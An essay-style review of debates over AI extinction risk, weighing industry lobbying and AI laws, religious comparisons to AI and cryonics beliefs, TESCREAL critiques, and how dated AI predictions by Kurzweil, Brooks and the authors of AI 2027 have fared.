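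Britain is a clearer case of a government choosing between the two. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Critics had feared this kind of decision. But the government justified it mainly by citing crime and national security, so it might have made the same decision without any concern about superintelligence.

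### Does talk of doom serve the industry?

Bender and Hanna call estimates of the probability of doom "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of AI companies' technology and too distracted to notice the harm it does. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because a warning that a system could kill everyone is also a claim that it is very powerful. In a June 2023 editorial, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editors of *Nature* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

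Investment did rise as the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. However, the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 could easily explain both the money and the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety, which, if true, is hard to reconcile with a strategy of advertising danger. But a company can benefit from a general reputation for building dangerously powerful technology and still want to hide particular failures.

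Many people who warn of extinction work in the industry, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement on the subject. But some of the best-known warnings come from people who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity may die out, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Hanna later told KQED, wrongly, that he works there. Geoffrey Hinton also left Google to speak freely.

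Sceptics' motives are open to suspicion too. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta develops AI, so it has an interest in avoiding laws about dangerous models. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he argued partly that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that could be just as disruptive. A politician can therefore use the distraction argument to reject a law that the industry dislikes.

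In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price objects that *Nature* questioned the motives of leading scientists without comparable expertise on its side. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to check a warning even when the person giving it might profit, but it does not mean that person should also draft the law.

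### What developers asked for and what became law

The charge that companies use talk of extinction to write their own rules is easier to test, because some of their lobbying is public. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It argued mainly that the United States must stay ahead of China. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

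California's vetoed 2024 bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and made it easier to sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. The milder law Newsom signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the law, but OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European rules instead.

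New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended bill, though they preferred a national law. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

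Illinois has passed laws on present harms, including a 2025 ban on using AI to provide therapy. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect developers from liability if their models contributed to a disaster, such as one that killed 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill is the critics' best American example, because OpenAI was offering openness about catastrophic risk in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

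The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of danger. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with the most serious risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Act's rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Dozens of European companies, including the French developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because they thought the rules were unclear and would make Europe less competitive.

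The critics are partly right about the outcome. California and New York let companies write the safety plans they must follow, which is close to self-regulation, and Europe delayed its rules on present harms while its rules for powerful models went ahead. But people worried about catastrophe had pushed for the stricter American bills, and most of the large developers fought the first of them. Companies that asked for less regulation usually cited competition and innovation, not extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in ways that make their lobbying hard to explain by a single industry interest.

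### Does alarm make people give up?

Pinker asks in *Enlightenment Now* why anyone who thinks humanity is doomed would make sacrifices to reduce the danger. He complains that few writers on technological risk consider the effects of "the drumbeat of doom". He cites a 2013 survey in which most people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones because the outlook is so bleak.

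The survey is by Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. They questioned 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia about threats in general, not AI. They also asked whether people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. These are the percentages who agreed with each statement:

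| Respondent's estimate for the next 100 years | Look after ourselves | Transform our way of life |
|---|---|---|
| Way of life ends: below 50% | 42 | 77 |
| Way of life ends: 50% or more | 52 | 79 |
| Humans wiped out: below 50% | 44 | 78 |
| Humans wiped out: 50% or more | 60 | 77 |

Pinker reported the 52% correctly but left out the 79%. Far more of the pessimists favoured change than favoured looking after their own, and many must have agreed with both. His case is stronger for extinction, since pessimists about it were 16 percentage points more likely than others to want to look after their own, though they were about as keen on change. People who thought extinction more likely also tended to be more concerned about global problems, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.26). The survey can't show whether fear makes people withdraw or withdrawn people expect the worst, and people can agree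 that the world must change without doing anything about it. In *Many fear the worst for humanity*, Randle suggests that such fears could drive a much greater effort or erode people's faith in society.

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Émile Torres replied to Pinker that fear can also motivate people, and that fear for the future was the main reason Torres took up the subject. One researcher's experience is weak evidence about the general public. But Pinker had given no evidence that alarm discourages people more than it motivates them, and Torres was right to ask for it.

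Pinker's historical examples show governments overreacting out of fear rather than giving in to fatalism. According to *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, he cites the nuclear arms race of the 1960s and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as cases in which fear of a hypothetical disaster made the world more dangerous. *Nature*'s editors similarly worry that fear of an all-powerful AI will make countries race to build it first.

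Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in advocacy, report that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They attribute this partly to people's reluctance to think about death, and find that people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, Pinker has a point that warnings of doom are a poor way to get people to act, but such warnings are also unlikely to distract people from present harms, because people avoid thinking about them.

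### Where the two concerns agree and compete

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral researchers in AI, argue that work on current problems could also help to prevent extinction. They were answering the same critics as Price, who thinks that good regulation has to deal with both present harms and extinction risk. The two camps sometimes want the same thing. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR agreed with the letter's call for watermarks that distinguish real from synthetic media. A policy working group quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". A duty to report incidents, or to let outsiders inspect a model, could expose a biased system as well as a dangerous one.

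Some critics say that no separate work on superintelligence is needed, because any AI catastrophe would require human recklessness, greed or carelessness, which governments should restrain anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that preventing those failings may require research into extreme scenarios, to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that every disaster would involve an obvious failing, since several research groups could each act reasonably and still create a danger together.

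A shared measure helps both causes only if the law covers both. California's 2025 law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and it applies only to developers of very large models, so it would not have helped Robert Williams. Research can also help one cause without helping the other. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased and toxic material from training data might make a model fairer but do little to stop a more capable one from escaping control. Price accepts that time and money are limited, so a funder sometimes has to choose.

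The sharpest conflict is over whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download. Someone worried about a few companies holding too much power, as Gebru and her colleagues are, has a reason to favour publication, because it lets outsiders inspect, adapt and compete with the companies' systems. But a company cannot recall a model once others have copies, which gives people worried about extinction a reason to oppose publishing the most capable models.

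## Are these beliefs a substitute for religion?

Several critics think religion can explain why people with nothing to sell believe in revival after freezing or in a coming superintelligence. In their view, these beliefs offer an escape from death, a great event to prepare for, and a community to prepare with.

### How the critics make the comparison

In his 2001 column, Shermer described Robert Ettinger, Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle as the trinity of cryonics, who preach that technology will wash away "the sin of death". He compared the transhumanist F. M. Esfandiary to Saul, who became Paul, because Esfandiary had also taken a new name, FM-2030. He would have turned 100 in 2030, when believers expected nanotechnology to make cryonics work. Shermer, who had been an evangelical Christian before he gave up religion in college, wrote that he doubted the cryonicists precisely because he wanted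 to believe them.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made a similar complaint about his fellow computer scientists in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He called their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs, including that people are only patterns of information and that subjective experience is unimportant or doesn't exist. The most dramatic belief is that computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this an eschatology, the theological term for a doctrine about the end of the world.

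The programmer Maciej Cegłowski compared fear of AI to religion in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view judges the visitors' arguments, and after an hour may be completely convinced. Someone who takes the outside view notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence also looks bad from outside, because it has a being with the powers of God, an urgent deadline, a few heroes who must save the world, and a need for money. He counted four ways it promises immortality.

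Cegłowski kept this apart from his objections to the arguments themselves. One of those is that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked his cat into a carrier. (Most cat owners do get the cat to the vet eventually.)

Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* puts more emphasis on power. He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces the world's problems to technical ones, promises to overcome death and every other limit, and gives billionaires a moral reason to expand their companies. Wendy Grossman, in her August 2026 article for The Skeptic, cites the book as showing that ideas which were once comic are "not so funny" now. Her article, filed under "Cults", begins with three Americans who toured the British media claiming to be immortal. When another guest suggested that they make wills in her favour, since they were never going to die, they were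 reluctant. This story has little to do with cryonics customers, who expect to die and take out life insurance to pay for their preservation.

### Which parallels are documented?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has done much more to document the resemblance. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular books about robots and AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) gives page references, mostly to Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

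The promise of salvation is well documented in these books. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to escape their bodies by uploading their minds, and future machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. Dates are also easy to document, including Kurzweil's 2045 and the 2030 in FM-2030's name. Geraci also found exceptions. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and the AI writer David Levy does not say clearly whether people will upload themselves.

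The comparison with ancient apocalyptic texts is weaker. In those texts, God destroys an evil world and rewards the righteous in a better one. Kurzweil's singularity also promises a better world, but most people who warn of extinction by AI describe a disaster that rewards nobody, and they want to prevent it. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, nevertheless extends Geraci's comparison to them. It calls the feared superintelligence "quasi-magical" and then lists dates on which people have predicted an apocalypse. No such list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

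The comparison to an elect, a chosen group who will be saved, rests mostly on the critics' wording. Cryonics providers accept almost anyone who can pay, and Ettinger wanted everybody to be frozen. Cegłowski's description of lone heroes is his impression of how people in the technology industry see themselves, supported by a few anecdotes. Shermer's references to a trinity and to Saul are jokes that would fit any movement with three well-known authors and a convert.

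Geraci also claims that these beliefs come from the Jewish and Christian background of Western culture. He supports this by contrasting the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religion affects how a society receives robots, but it doesn't show how Moravec or Kurzweil came to believe in uploading, because people who dread death could develop similar hopes without inheriting them from the Book of Revelation.

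It is also unclear how many technologists share the beliefs. Geraci quotes a later remark by Lanier that books about the singularity are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in an evangelical bookshop. But when Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books. He counts a 2008 special report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, as evidence of the movement's growing importance, although most of the report's contributors thought the singularity was far off or impossible.

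Whether these beliefs amount to a religion depends on the definition. Geraci borrows a very broad one, in which religion is working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so would much of philosophy. Mike Anzis, who signed up for cryonics in 1985, replied under Shermer's column that cryonics has no dogma, moral code or tradition, and that no provider promises a particular result. On his definition, it isn't a religion. Another commenter, Shannon Vyff, had signed up with her family for what she called a very small chance. She also taught children's religious education classes at a Unitarian Universalist church, so cryonics was evidently not a substitute for religion for her.

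Geraci says his analysis holds whether or not the predictions come true. Shermer and Cegłowski, however, offer the comparison with religion as a reason for doubt.

### TESCREAL and the history of eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue instead that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity, historically by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other attitudes from that movement persist among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety procedures for those.

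*The TESCREAL Bundle* distinguishes two waves of eugenics, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). The first tried to change which people reproduced, while the second would use genetic engineering to enhance individuals. The paper's main historical link between eugenics and transhumanism is the British biologist Julian Huxley, whom the University of Fribourg describes as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. He was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and told a 1962 symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that human heredity was getting worse.

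The link to Huxley is real, but it can't support the whole argument. The organised transhumanist movement began in California three decades after his essay. Eugenics was mainstream in the early 20th century and also influenced demography, but people don't generally reject population statistics for that reason. A critic who claims that the old attitudes have survived needs evidence about people in the movement today.

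Nick Bostrom's writing provides some evidence of this kind. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic pressures" as one, although he expected other developments to make the problem irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he had claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people. This bears on how far to trust his judgement on such subjects, and it should worry people who admire his work. It doesn't establish what the members of seven movements believe, or whether a machine could escape human control.

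Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the acronym treats people who disagree profoundly as followers of one ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will lead to deaths. Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a time, according to Torres (2023) in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Brennan also points out that an effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Many others who worry about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came from outside these movements.

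Brennan concedes that the label identifies something, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most outsiders, including that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose quarrels would seem minor to a medieval peasant beside their shared belief in elections. Globaia, an educational organisation, notes in its guide to the paper that not everyone associated with an ideology holds all its views, and that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. The disagreements therefore weaken the paper's claim about ideologies less than they weaken any claim about what a particular person believes. Lanier's list of six beliefs is also an unreliable guide to individuals. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil, the best-known supposed believer, agreed with Lanier that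 subjective experience matters, and so did not accept all six.

Torres has also called TESCREALism a secular religion, invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan is less convincing about what Torres and the longtermists disagree on. Brennan first says that the real disagreement is about facts, such as whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years, but later says that it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The factual account is better, at least for AI risk, because someone who learned that extinction was likely within 30 years would have good reason to worry, whatever they thought of space colonies.

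### When does a suspicious origin matter?

A debunking argument lowers confidence in a belief only if people hold the belief because of the suspect cause and it lacks independent support. Suppose that technical evidence alone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and that an engineer then endorses it. If she endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, her endorsement raises the chance to about 31%. If we then learn that she badly wants the claim to be true, and had an 80% chance of endorsing it whether or not it was true, her endorsement is not evidence either way and the chance returns to 10%. It falls no further, because her wishes don't affect the technical evidence.

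In *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, Hanson (2001) summed up Shermer's argument as "too good to be true, so false". This is slightly unfair, since Shermer called success unlikely rather than impossible and also gave a technical argument. But Hanson was right about the religious part, because Shermer's wish to believe was a good reason to discount his own enthusiasm but not a reason to think that cryonics would fail.

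Cegłowski's outside view is a different argument, based on the track record of similar groups. If most groups that predict the end of the world are wrong, the next one starts with a low probability of being right. As with estimates of extinction, it is hard to choose the group for comparison. People who warn about AI resemble doomsday sects in some ways and scientists who warn about their own inventions in others. Cegłowski begins with the physicists at Los Alamos who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. From outside, this was a bizarre prophecy of doom, but the physicists took the question seriously and answered it with a calculation. He points out that they understood nuclear reactions well enough to trust the result. Nobody understands machine intelligence that well, which is a reason to do more research rather than rely on the outside view alone.

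Max Marty's survey of cryonicists gave little support to the obvious idea that fear of death explains the belief that a person preserved today will probably be revived, and Vyff signed up without expecting success. The evidence for this belief also varies greatly between its parts. Experiments show that brain tissue can keep much of its structure under good conditions, but there is far less evidence that anyone will build the machines to repair a whole brain, or want to use them. A debunking argument is therefore quite effective against confidence in those later steps, where hope can most influence judgement, but it hardly affects the claim about tissue, because microscope images don't depend on anyone's hopes.

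Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for the belief that AI could cause human extinction, because almost nobody wants it to be true. A critic needs to propose another motive, such as the wish to be important or to belong to a group. Such motives may well affect some people, but they don't explain Hinton's and Bengio's views well, since both had successful careers before they began to worry, and the worry cast doubt on the value of their own work. The belief also has support that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, including the attack on Hugging Face and Stuart Russell's argument about the off switch. Neither shows that extinction is likely. That conclusion requires several further steps that rest on personal judgement, and a person's friends and hopes could easily influence those judgements enough to raise an estimate from 2% to 20%.

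### Critics have motives too

The same kind of argument works against critics. For decades the Society for Cryobiology could expel members who promoted cryonics, so a cryobiologist who privately thought it plausible had good reason to keep quiet. If most cryobiologists would have dismissed cryonics in public whatever they thought, those dismissals are weak evidence, like the hopeful engineer's endorsement. However, the toxicity of cryoprotectants and the damage done by ice are still problems for cryonics, whatever its critics' motives.

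Discomfort with strange ideas is harder to measure, but it sometimes shows in the writing. Amor Mundi's *Bitter Living Through Pseudo-Science* (2013) calls transhumanists a "Robot Cult" and repeatedly tells a defender of cryonics that he is going to die. Its best argument is that far fewer people have cryonics arrangements than work in ordinary cryobiology. This refutes the defender's suggestion that cryonics had mainstream support, but a small following doesn't make an idea false. Most of the rest ridicules shiny robot bodies and comic-book superheroes, which will entertain readers who already find the subject absurd but gives others no reason to change their minds.

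Lanier is unusually open that he thinks deciding whether computers deserve moral concern is ultimately a matter of faith, and that he excludes them because of his own "particular faith". He adds that his colleagues resent this. He therefore had a professional incentive to accept the beliefs he criticised, so the argument that works against the cryobiologists fails against him. Motives have to be investigated person by person, and even then they only help in judging how much weight to give someone's opinion and can't replace the evidence about brains or machines.

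### What the comparison is good for

The comparison with religion is a useful reminder to check for particular mistakes. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can ask whether a believer would accept equally thin evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. For example, a cryonicist who trusts a few micrographs showing good preservation in the outer layer of one brain should give equal weight to a few that show poor preservation.

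Group pressure is a reasonable worry in small communities whose members read and fund each other. Cegłowski says that outlandish ideas earn people credibility among AI risk enthusiasts, because they show the courage to follow an argument to the end. Brennan, who is much more sympathetic, describes something similar among effective altruists and rationalists, who talk about "getting off the crazy train" when an argument's conclusions become too extreme. According to Brennan, they become uncomfortable when anyone asks how they chose where to get off. It is useful to check whether informed outsiders reach similar conclusions after studying the same arguments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters and the AI specialists reached different conclusions. That doesn't show which group was wrong, but it gives the specialists reason to ask how much they had influenced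 each other.

Naming a date is not a fault in itself, because it allows a prediction to be proved wrong. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some of them decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could observe it. Their original prediction was better than the revised one because it could be proved wrong. Kurzweil's predictions for 2029 and 2045 can be too, provided that he and his readers agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Cryonicists usually give no date for revival, so their prediction cannot be tested in this way.

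The quality of preservation, however, can be checked now. Shermer compared cryonics to a religion in 2001, but by 2013, according to Amor Mundi, he was an adviser to the Brain Preservation Foundation, which tests one of the central claims of cryonics.

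## Whose predictions have come true?

Anyone can check a dated prediction without knowing its author's motives, but authors often grade their own predictions. Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they "held up pretty well". Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to write *AI 2027*, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 most confident predictions about 2025 as correct.

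Outside assessments are rarer. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had already studied when people expect human-level AI, recruited volunteers to mark Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. A second round covered his predictions for 2019, and Slashdot reported the results in *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019*. *2025 in AI predictions* assesses forecasts by several people on both sides. The table uses outside assessments where they exist.

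| Who | When | Prediction | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Ettinger | 1964 | Freezing the dead becomes standard practice within about five years | Failed. Providers hold about 600 people |
| FM-2030 | Before 2000 | People will be ageless in 2030 | Not due. He died in 2000, and no treatment stops ageing |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1980s | A computer beats the best human chess player by 1998 | Correct. Deep Blue won in 1997 |
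| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence exist within 30 years | Failed, unless "the means" includes the methods in use in 2023 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 105 statements about life in 2019 | 24% true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Circuits made of carbon nanotubes are common by 2019 | Failed. Computers still use silicon |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
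| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | Failed. The best score was 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | The leading AI company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in late 2025 | Correct. OpenAI's was about $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027 | Not due |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979 | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Failed. Deep Blue could only play chess |
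| Brooks | 2018 | The "next big thing" after deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Correct by his own marking |
| Brooks | 2018 | No driverless taxi picks people up anywhere they like in a major US city before 2032 | Disputed. Waymo does, with remote human help |
| Brooks | 2018 | No robot in regular use carries parcels from van to house before 2028 | On course. Nobody has demonstrated one |
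| Yann LeCun | 2022 | A model trained only on text never learns that an object moves with the table it stands on | Failed within about a year |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | A 2.3% chance of what became AI's 2025 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | It happened in July 2025 |

### Kurzweil's marks

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong's volunteers rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine people he recruited directly rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. According to Armstrong, Kurzweil had put his own score at 102 out of 108 (94%) in one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another.

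The predictions for 2019 did worse. All the assessors who rated them agreed that five were plainly false, and most of these were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected telephone calls to project three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether someone was in the room. The highest-rated prediction was that society would still have an underclass. The second-highest, which was more impressive for 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but databases would still record almost everything they did.

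Kurzweil's accuracy therefore fell as he looked further ahead, which is a reason for caution about a singularity he forecast 40 years ahead. A commenter under Armstrong's results pointed out that he also did much better on software than on hardware and biology. Automatic transcription and machine translation on a phone were ordinary by about 2019, although he was too early about many other things. His record therefore supports his forecast of human-level AI in 2029 more than his forecast of medical nanobots.

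The percentages depend on how the assessor divides the text. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys but that local roads would mostly remain conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the one change he predicted had not happened. Armstrong also had no baseline, because nobody knows how many of these statements an average person would have got right in 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also complained that his predictions are hard to score. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

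### How *AI 2027* is doing

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real progress with the speed in their scenario, so a score of 1 means exactly on pace. Averaging across categories gave about 0.65. Averaging all 15 predictions would have given 0.75, but seven of those concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. To their credit, they chose the method that made them look worse.

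Programming scores rose more slowly than Lifland and Kokotajlo expected. Faulty tests may explain some of the shortfall, because an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found them in at least 59% of 138 difficult SWE-bench problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. Lifland and Kokotajlo also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at two months or less. Their revenue forecast was closer. Their scenario had the leading company's annualised revenue reaching $55 billion in 2026, and Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

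If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, AI would go from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts got later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they have since become slightly earlier.

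In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes the scenario as an attempt to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it would be unfair to call the scenario wrong because one event happened in a different month. But its overall timing can be judged as a forecast, because it was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. If superintelligence arrived in 2040, the scenario would clearly have been wrong about timing.

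Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was published in 2021 and covered the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions include American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022, and a wave of AI propaganda that did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent.

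A larger group with similar expectations also forecast 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. They underestimated the top score on a hacking test, forecasting 62% when the best system reached 82%. They also expected three AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

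Those who expected such machines after 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected them sooner. The results therefore support the group's sense of how fast benchmark scores rise, but are little help in predicting when machines will replace workers.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks labels most of his predictions "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them easier to get right than Kurzweil's. If a technology is late or never arrives, Brooks is correct and Kurzweil is wrong. New technology is often late, so a cautious forecaster using this format can build an excellent record. A fair comparison would measure how close each event came to the predicted date, and Brooks partly does this when he admits he was too optimistic. For example, he thought tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in that business has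 since paused its flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon.

His best-known success is less clear than it looks in the table. He had predicted the next big thing "beyond deep learning", and decided in 2024 that this was large language models, though he admits he did not know in advance what it would be. But language models are deep learning systems, by his own explanation of how they work. A strict judge could say that the next big thing was more deep learning, and that the prediction is still open.

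The dispute over taxis also depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but staff elsewhere can look through the cameras and tell a car what to do when its software can't resolve a situation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. Brooks uses a separate category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies seem to have delivered something, but not what they promised.

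In the summer, Brooks (2026) relaxed this definition in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* when he assessed a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. He counted Waymo's service as driverless and still expected to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. But under the same definition, his 2032 prediction would be wrong. He was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly, but by the definition most passengers would use, he was wrong about when the first proper service would appear.

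His most accurate predictions have been about robots in the physical world. No one has demonstrated a robot that can find its way around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, or help a frail person wash and get out of bed. In 2018 he expected work on these problems to go faster than it has. He now predicts that the dexterity of robot hands in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

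### Tests that language models were supposed to fail

In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He argued that no text explains something so obvious, so even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. ChatGPT and similar systems soon answered correctly when asked what would happen to the object. They had evidently learned enough about pushing and moving from text that mentioned these things indirectly.

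François Chollet published a more careful test in 2019, a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI, in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did badly at first, which critics took as evidence that they mostly recall what they have seen. The best models now solve about 98% of the original puzzles. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released a third version consisting of small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The 62.7% is fairer to compare with other models' scores because it comes from the standard set-up.

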